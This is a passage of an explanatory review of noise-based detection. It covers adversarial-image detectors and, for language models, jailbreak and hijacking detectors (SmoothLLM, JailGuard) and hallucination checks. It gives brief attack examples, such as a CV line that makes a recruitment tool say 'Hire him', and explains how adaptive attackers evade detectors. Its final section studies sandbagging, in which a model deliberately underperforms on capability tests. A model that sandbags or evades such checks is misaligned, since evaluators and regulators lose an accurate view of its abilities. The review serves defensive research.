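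Tramèr and colleagues found that almost all of the thirteen defences they examined had been through adaptive tests by their creators, but that these tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that a detector works, even though a successful attack is strong evidence against it.

### HASI's test of itself

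HASI adjusts the amount of noise to the model's confidence. Its designers tested it against an attacker who knows the design, running the attack at four settings that put increasing weight on evading the detector. The table gives the average L₂ size of the change to the image and the detection rate for each setting.

| Setting | Change, VGG16 | Detection, VGG16 | Change, ResNet50 | Detection, ResNet50 |
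|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 99% | 2.7 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 99% | 1.4 | 100% |
| 3 | 10.1 | 95% | 8.5 | 84% |
| 4 | 41.6 | 81% | 47.0 | 39% |

Samavatian and colleagues conclude that HASI resists informed attacks, because the images that evade it have visible changes that other methods could detect. This argument is reasonable for the 39% result on ResNet50, because the changes there were several times larger than in most of their ordinary attacks.

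However, the VGG16 results suggest that the test was too weak. In the same paper, HASI caught only 67% of images from an ordinary Carlini-Wagner L₀ attack, which changed them by an average of 10.4. That detection rate is lower than in any of the four informed settings, and the change is a quarter of that in setting 4. An informed attacker could always use the ordinary attack, so a strong informed attack should never be detected more often than an ordinary one that changes images by a similar amount. The informed attack was probably weak because, as the appendix describes it, it does not account for the noise that HASI adds. HASI's detection rate against a well-designed attack is therefore unknown.

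### The missing tests of weight and activation noise

Wang and colleagues evaluated model mutation testing only against fixed attacks. Their black-box attack used a substitute network and was designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector. No one appears to have published a test of the method against an attacker who knows about it. The closest available evidence is HASI's test, because the finished HASI system drops weights at random. However, HASI draws new noise for each run instead of reusing mutated networks that remain accurate.

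The evidence on activation noise comes mainly from dropout. There seems to be no comparable test of a detector that adds Gaussian noise to hidden layers, but noise has been tested in classifiers that use it to resist attacks rather than detect them. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested such defences on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with attackers who saw only the model's scores and averaged them over repeated queries. The attacks succeeded almost 80% of the time against input noise and about 70% against noise on hidden features. This modest gap doesn't show that hidden layers are a safer place for noise, because the noise levels weren't matched.

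The lack of a successful attack on model mutation testing doesn't show that it is secure. Its score also measures how stable a label is under random changes, and an attacker can take that stability into account wherever the noise is added.

### Why sensitivity to noise isn't a reliable sign

These detectors fail because they rely on sensitivity to noise, which images from common attacks have but some misclassified images lack. Attacks such as PGD and Carlini-Wagner produce this sensitivity as a side effect, because they search for an image that gets the wrong label without requiring that label to be stable under noise.

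Hosseini and colleagues call this a subtle property, meaning that a network can classify well without it. They found that the adversarial cone had disappeared for images that evaded the log-odds test. Adding noise no longer shifted the network's output towards the true class, and the wrong label was nearly as stable as the label of a clean image. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255, the same limit that Roth and colleagues had used, so it did not need larger changes to make the wrong labels stable.

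They also repeatedly retrained a detector on the latest images that had evaded it. The final version caught 2.9% of new adaptive attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, so it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones. More training examples didn't help because each new detector still accepted other mislabelled images.

Carlini and Wagner give a simple example of the same mistake with a detector that uses no noise. It worked on MNIST because clean digits almost always have pure black pixels around the border, while attacked ones often have slightly brighter pixels there. This difference came from how MNIST was made, and they found no equivalent on CIFAR-10.

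### Can fresh or secret noise help?

Fresh noise on each check helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, even if defenders use it to make the checks unpredictable. Suppose a detector catches an image with probability 90%, independently each time. It will catch all of ten attempts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one attempt succeeds 65% of the time. A detector that reused the same noise would give the same answer every time.

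Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), and found it in a classifier protected by random noise. They also compared three noise-based classifiers with versions that reused fixed noise. Two were about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two patterns and 88% with three. Unpredictability therefore made some difference to DiffPure, but most of its robustness came from the denoising.

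A defender could instead keep the noise, or the whole model, secret. Carlini and Wagner tested this for dropout on MNIST by giving the attacker a model trained on different data from the defender's. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time, and allowing about 15% more distortion raised this to 98%. If an attack carries over to a separately trained network, hiding the random values used in one network is unlikely to stop it.

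Other random defences have also done badly once attackers average out the randomness. In tests in *DRIFT* (2025), a classifier protected by a series of random image transformations fell below 10% accuracy on two networks. DRIFT itself, which uses trained random filters, stayed above 50%. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) explains that some defences survive because averaging cancels random variation but doesn't remove a systematic bias that misdirects the attacker.

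### Limited queries and costlier attacks

Averaging takes many queries if the attacker can't see inside the model. A service that limits queries or charges for them could make an attack impractical even if the detector would eventually fail. In the tests in *Random Logit Scaling*, an attacker who averaged ten answers at each step could use up to 10,000 queries per image.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) evaluated the log-odds test against less informed attackers, who had query access and between 1% and 100% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacks that failed was on average 19.3 percentage points higher than against an unprotected network. The average gain was only 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, rejecting suspect images also prevented the attacker from using them to train a copy of the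 classifier.

A detector might also be worth having if it forces attackers to make larger changes. Dropout did this better than the other defences Carlini and Wagner tested. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to evade dropout was about five times larger than for the unprotected network, although people still couldn't see the change. On MNIST, the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to being visible. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

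The same argument applies to modern AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and algorithms can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort required. Automation could reduce that effort again. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break published defences, the best group of agents broke 37% of those with real research code and 87% of simplified, homework-style versions. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, and much stronger models are now available, so designing a new attack for each detector probably takes less effort today.

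### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, as Lucas and colleagues describe it, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, like Cao and Gong's classifier, but it also gives a mathematical guarantee. The theory, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, limits how much a small change to the image can alter the vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies get the same label, where p is more than half, then no change with an L₂ length below

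σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.58. The formula is the one that gave the distance to a flat boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case. It applies to every attacker, including one who knows everything about the defence. In practice the defender estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

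A detector could use this guarantee by flagging any image for which the network's ordinary label differs from the majority label. If the majority label is correct for a clean image and the guarantee covers the attacker's change, the majority label is also correct for the attacked image. The detector will therefore flag the attacked image if the network mislabels it. But a defender who trusts the majority label could return that label instead of using a detector.

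The guarantee also covers only short distances and requires a classifier that works well on noisy images. The changes that evaded the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 1.1, nearly twice the distance in the example. An ordinary label-change detector has no such guarantee, because it accepts an input with a stable label even when the label is wrong.

### If detection worked, classification would too

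Tramèr proved that a detector robust up to distance ε can be used to build a classifier robust up to ε/2. Ignoring computing time, detectors can therefore withstand changes at most twice as large as classifiers can.

The classifier first runs the detector on the image and returns the detector's label if the detector accepts it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that one.

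To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2. The search will find an acceptable image, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of the attacked image, and the attacked image is within ε/2 of x, so the found image is at most ε from x. The detector is robust up to that distance, so the label must be correct. By the same argument, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

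This gives a check on claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists, but the best one Tramèr knew of had about 79%. To estimate a published detector's robust accuracy, Tramèr subtracted its miss rate, its false positive rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of 14 detectors, the result was higher than the best known classifier's robust accuracy at half the distance. Three of the 14 detectors use random noise.

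| Detector | Dataset and distance | Implied accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L₂ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The log-odds test passed this check even though other researchers had already broken it, so passing is not evidence of security. The test's headline results against PGD would have failed the check. A 99.1% detection rate, a 0.2% false positive rate and an error rate of about 4% on clean images would imply an accuracy of about 95%. The 66% figure probably reflects the lower detection rate that Roth and colleagues measured against informed attackers.

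The search in the proof covers far too many images to run in practice, so the result doesn't rule out an efficient detector. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction uses no extra data. The proof also needs a distance measure in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for adversarial patches, where the attacker changes one area of the image, doesn't have this property. The theorem concerns the worst possible attack, so it doesn't apply to detectors meant only to catch common attacks or make attacks harder.

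Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory closely. The best guaranteed robust accuracy that Tramèr considered on CIFAR-10 was 37% for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

### A classifier trained to use noise

In *DIGN* (November 2026), Ye, Wang and Zhou present a classifier that learns to use input noise. They start with an adversarially trained network, freeze its weights, and insert small trainable units before its activation functions, which adds about 6% to the parameter count. They train these units on attacked images with added Gaussian noise. To classify an image, the system adds noise, smooths the result with 50 passes of an edge-preserving filter, and makes one prediction.

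With noise and the new training, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.3% on clean images and 76.1% under AutoAttack, where the attacker knew the whole system and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The original network's accuracy under attack was 47.0%. Adding noise without the new training reduced this to 39.0%, and training the whole network with noise from scratch gave 46.0%. Of these three ways of using noise, only the one with the new training improved accuracy under attack.

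An attacker uses gradients to choose how to change the image. Ye and colleagues compared the gradients for two draws of noise by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average absolute value of the cosine was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.02 with the trained units but no filter. With the trained units, a change that works for one draw is therefore of little use for the next, so an attacker has to average over more draws to find a direction that works for most of them.

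This also makes the defence hard to test. If the gradients are about equally long, the average signed cosine of 0.00095 implies that the random part of a gradient has about 1,050 times the variance of the part shared by all draws. Even after averaging 30 draws, the error would be about six times as large as the shared part. With noise alone, it would be about a fifth as large. Some of the error cancels over the many steps of an attack, but 30 draws may still be too few. Increasing the draws from 5 to 30 lowered accuracy under PGD from 74.9% to 68.7% without the filter, but only from 80.5% to 79.7% with it.

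Accuracy was about 76% under two other attacks, one of which used only the model's scores, so hard-to-estimate gradients are less likely to explain the whole improvement. But DIGN's accuracy at 8/255 is close to the 79% that Tramèr gave for the best classifier at half that distance, and an improvement that large should be checked with independent attacks. These accuracies are also for single predictions with fresh noise, so an attacker who can resubmit an image may succeed more often.

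## How is random noise used to detect attacks and hidden behaviour in language models?

Researchers have added random noise to the prompts, activations and weights of language models, mostly for different purposes. They alter prompts to detect attacks. They have added noise to activations mainly to check whether an answer is reliable, and to weights mainly to check whether a model is hiding capabilities. If a model's answers vary under noise, the prompt may therefore be an attack, or the model may not know the answer.

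A language model's answers are harder to compare than an image classifier's labels. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a detector can count how often noise changes the label. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, and it usually chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary even without added noise.

### Random changes to the prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. One automated attack, GCG, appends a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request, and needs about 256,000 queries to find the string. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that some kinds of random change to 10% of the string's characters cut the attack's success rate to below 1%.

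SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, by inserting new characters, replacing scattered ones, or replacing a continuous block. The model answers every copy, and a separate check classifies each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers whose classification matches the majority.

If each copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence blocks the attack with probability

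Σₜ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. With eight copies, this is 99% for α = 0.8 but only 41% for α = 0.4. A majority vote therefore works well against fragile attacks and poorly against attacks that survive most changes.

Without a defence, the GCG attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at scattered positions, both rates fell below 1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in ordinary language. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

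The changes also make the model less accurate on ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead uses changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, and trains a small network to choose between them.

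### Measuring disagreement between answers

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to detect hijacking as well as jailbreaks. In a hijacking attack, the attacker puts an instruction in text that the model is processing, such as a line in a CV that makes a recruitment tool answer "Hire him". The answer contains nothing harmful, and if the attack fails, the model does its original task instead of refusing. A defence that looks for refusals therefore misses hijacking.

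JailGuard compares the answers with one another:

1. Make eight altered versions of the prompt and get the model's answer to each.
2. Turn each answer into a vector by averaging standard vectors for its words.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of answers.
4. Divide each answer's similarities by their sum, which gives a list Qᵢ that adds up to 1.
5. For every pair of lists, compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₓ Qᵢ(x) log(Qᵢ(x)/Qⱼ(x)), which is zero if the lists are identical.
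6. Flag the prompt if any divergence reaches 0.02, or if every answer is a refusal.

JailGuard can flag a prompt because of a single unusual answer. If seven answers are identical and the eighth has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to them, the largest divergence is 0.012 and the prompt passes. At a similarity of 0.7, the largest divergence is 0.031 and JailGuard flags the prompt. An attack that fails in 40% of copies will fail at least once in eight copies 98% of the time, so this rule can catch attacks that a majority vote would miss. But the rule is also sensitive to harmless variation. If an ordinary prompt has a 5% chance of an unusual answer on each run, at least one of eight answers will be unusual 34% of the time.

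The default version of JailGuard changes each copy of the prompt by inserting punctuation, translating the text into a random language and back, or inserting the string "[Mask]" at random places. About half the copies get the "[Mask]" change, which is five times as likely to alter a character in the three sentences with the most frequently repeated words as one elsewhere. Long role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat their key instructions, so this concentrates the changes where they are most likely to break the attack.

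Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard with GPT-3.5 on 4,000 text attacks, half of them hijacks, and 6,000 ordinary prompts. They also swapped parts between JailGuard and SmoothLLM. The false positive rates in the table were calculated from their precision and recall figures.

| Changes to the prompt | Decision rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | Majority vote on refusals | 45% | 6% |
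| JailGuard's mixture | Majority vote on refusals | 42% | 5% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | Divergence | 84% | 36% |
| JailGuard's mixture | Divergence | 86% | 14% |

The decision rule accounts for nearly all of the difference in detection. How the prompt is changed mainly affects false positives, and only under the more sensitive rule. SmoothLLM alters 10% of the characters, which disturbs the answers to ordinary prompts much more than JailGuard's lighter changes do.

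These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mixture using 70% of the data, then reported results on all of it. A false positive rate of 14% would also be a serious problem in practice. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, only about one in 17 flagged prompts would be an attack. Open-ended requests, such as asking for names for a chat group, cause false positives because the answers differ every time. Making more copies doesn't solve this. Detection rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32, but for most kinds of change, overall accuracy peaked between six and 14 copies and then fell.

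Some attacks also still work after the changes. JailGuard missed one written as a request for help with a story in which a character carries valuables across a border unnoticed. The model responded to it as an ordinary request however JailGuard altered it, much as some misclassified images keep their wrong label under noise.

Neither paper includes a strong test against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Zhang and colleagues added harmless text full of repeated words to mislead JailGuard about which sentences to alter. This lowered detection by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, but they didn't search for a jailbreak that gets the same answer from the model after every change. Robey and colleagues used GCG to optimise attacks against a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM, but these were no stronger than ordinary GCG attacks. Image detectors passed similar tests before other researchers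 found attacks that evaded them.

By 2026, prompt perturbation was one of several established ways to detect jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) lists it alongside detectors that use hidden activations, gradients, output scores or a second language model. It reports that detectors based on hidden activations have attracted attention for their accuracy, but that those examining a single layer or a fixed direction are easily defeated by attackers who know how they work. Detectors based on hidden activations can need much less computation than prompt perturbation. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses an intermediate layer to measure how uncertain the model is about the next word at each position in the prompt. This takes one pass through the model and no training, whereas JailGuard needs eight complete answers, which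 cost about one cent per prompt at GPT-3.5 prices.

### Noise inside the model to detect hostile prompts

*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) comes closest to a detector that finds hostile prompts by adding noise to a model's activations. Its method assumes that a successful jailbreak is fragile, so suitable noise will make the model refuse. The paper compares adding noise to the prompt, to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token, or piece of a word, as it enters the model) and to the hidden states of an intermediate layer. It also varies the noise's strength, the dimensions it affects and the tokens that receive it, such as random tokens, harmful ones or the last one.

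The paper reports effective defence both with and without access to the model's internals. It also reports robustness to adaptive attacks, although the detector's own designers ran those tests. It compares noise added in places that most other detectors treat separately.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the embeddings and combines the results as the model generates each token. It is a defence that aims to produce a safe answer rather than detect an attack. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) detects attacks using a refusal loss, which measures the model's tendency to refuse a prompt. It checks the value of this loss and then the length of its gradient, which shows how quickly the loss responds to small changes. The second check also tests for instability, but it measures a slope instead of counting changed answers.

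### Noise inside the model to detect unreliable answers

The hallucination detector of Liu and colleagues tests whether a model still gives the same answer when its internal computation changes slightly. Ordinary sampling already produces varied answers, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice of words is. But these answers all come from the same model, so they don't show whether a slightly different model that fits the training data equally well would have answered differently.

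To estimate that, Liu and colleagues add noise to the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They use roughly the top third of the layers and draw each noise value uniformly between zero and a small maximum, 0.07 in their main example. They generate ten answers, each with its own noise and a temperature of 0.5, and compute the answer entropy

H = −Σⱼ p(aⱼ) log p(aⱼ)

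where p(aⱼ) is the share of samples that end in answer aⱼ. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree. If two of three samples answer 3 and the other answers 4, it is 0.28 with base-10 logarithms. For mathematics questions, only the final number counts, so differences in the reasoning don't raise the score. For questions with free-form answers, the detector first groups answers that mean the same thing.

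Adding the noise improved detection in all 18 combinations of six small models and three sets of questions. The AUROC, which here measures how well the entropy separates questions the model gets wrong from those it gets right, rose by an average of 0.046 on GSM8K (school mathematics), 0.020 on CSQA (common sense) and 0.011 on TriviaQA (general knowledge). Liu and colleagues suggest the gain is larger for mathematics because uncertainty builds up over several steps of reasoning.

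They also compared activation noise with changing the input by shuffling the worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. Every row includes ordinary random sampling.

| Added variation | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.774 |
| Shuffled examples | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.783 |
| Activation noise | 0.827 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
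| Both | 0.828 | 0.730 | 0.792 |

Activation noise was clearly better on mathematics and only slightly better on the other two datasets. Some of that advantage comes from tuning, since Liu and colleagues chose the noise level separately for each model and dataset. When they used one relative noise level for all three datasets, the AUROC on GSM8K was 0.799, and the gain was about half as large as before. Shuffling examples is also a limited form of input noise, because it leaves the question unchanged.

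The choice of layer mattered less. On CSQA with Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.676 without noise, between 0.691 and 0.700 with noise in only the upper, middle or lower layers, and 0.707 with noise in every layer. The lower layers tolerated less noise, because its effects accumulate on the way to the output.

The kind of noise made more difference. Many language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers, so the dropout detectors built for image classifiers can't be applied to them directly. When Liu and colleagues randomly removed 1% of the upper MLP outputs, accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.1% to 67.5%, compared with 70.8% under small additive noise. They suggest that removing an important activation loses information that a small change would preserve.

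The method adds no noticeable delay beyond generating ten answers, but it can't detect errors that the model makes consistently. With the smallest model, Gemma 2B, the AUROC on GSM8K was only 0.571 even with noise.

### The cost to safety guardrails

Noise that leaves a model's accuracy intact can still make it less safe. According to Ren and colleagues' paper on APEX, Shahani and colleagues found in 2025 that adding noise to a language model's hidden activations while it runs can weaken its safety guardrails. Tests such as GSM8K wouldn't reveal this damage, because they contain no harmful requests.

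This matters most if users see answers from the noisy runs. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by taking a majority vote over those answers, and a deployed system that did the same could answer a request that the unaltered model would refuse. A safer design would generate the user's answer without noise and use the noisy answers only to calculate the score. This requires generating one more answer. The developer would still have to keep the noisy answers from leaking and, if the model can use tools, stop the noisy runs from taking actions.

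*Re-Triggering Safeguards* uses activation noise against jailbreaks by relying on it to turn a harmful answer into a refusal, but Shahani and colleagues found that noise can also weaken refusals. Both effects are possible if noise disrupts whichever behaviour is more fragile for a given prompt. A detector could use both by flagging any switch between answering and refusing. If it looked only for new refusals, it would miss harmful requests that the noise had made the model more willing to answer.

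### Weight noise and deliberate underperformance

Developers and regulators test a model's capabilities to judge how safe it is to release. These tests would be misleading if the model were sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below its ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that adding Gaussian noise to a sandbagging model's weights can considerably improve its performance.

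Noise can raise a sandbagging model's score, even though damaging a network normally makes it perform worse. Suppose that an honest model and a sandbagging one both score 40% on a multiple-choice test, but the sandbagging model could score 70%. Noise will usually lower the honest model's score. If it disrupts the sandbagging before it destroys the other model's knowledge, that model's score might rise to 55%. The tester therefore tries several amounts of noise and looks for a rise. This method judges a whole model by its results on many questions, whereas model mutation testing judges a single input by its label.

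A small rise in accuracy under noise is weak evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming. In the hallucination experiments, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K went from 23.6% to 24.1% with activation noise, even though the model had not been told to underperform. A tester who tries many noise levels and keeps the best result will also find some gains by luck. Running the same procedure on models known not to be deliberately underperforming would show how large a rise to expect by chance.

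If a model starts below chance, noise can raise its score even while destroying all its knowledge. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a model that consistently avoids the right answer and scores 5% would rise towards 25%. That rise wouldn't show how much the model can do, although a score so far below chance is already strong evidence that it knows the answers.

Tice and colleagues tested models that had been prompted or fine-tuned to underperform, or "sandbag". In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, they point out that a developer can cause sandbagging deliberately or it can arise unintentionally. A test that detects sandbagging in a model instructed to do it may not work on one that developed the behaviour in training, where underperformance might be more closely tied to the abilities it hides. If noise damages the underperformance and the hidden abilities at the same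 rate, the model's score won't rise, so a flat or falling score doesn't rule out sandbagging. The test also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside evaluator may not have.
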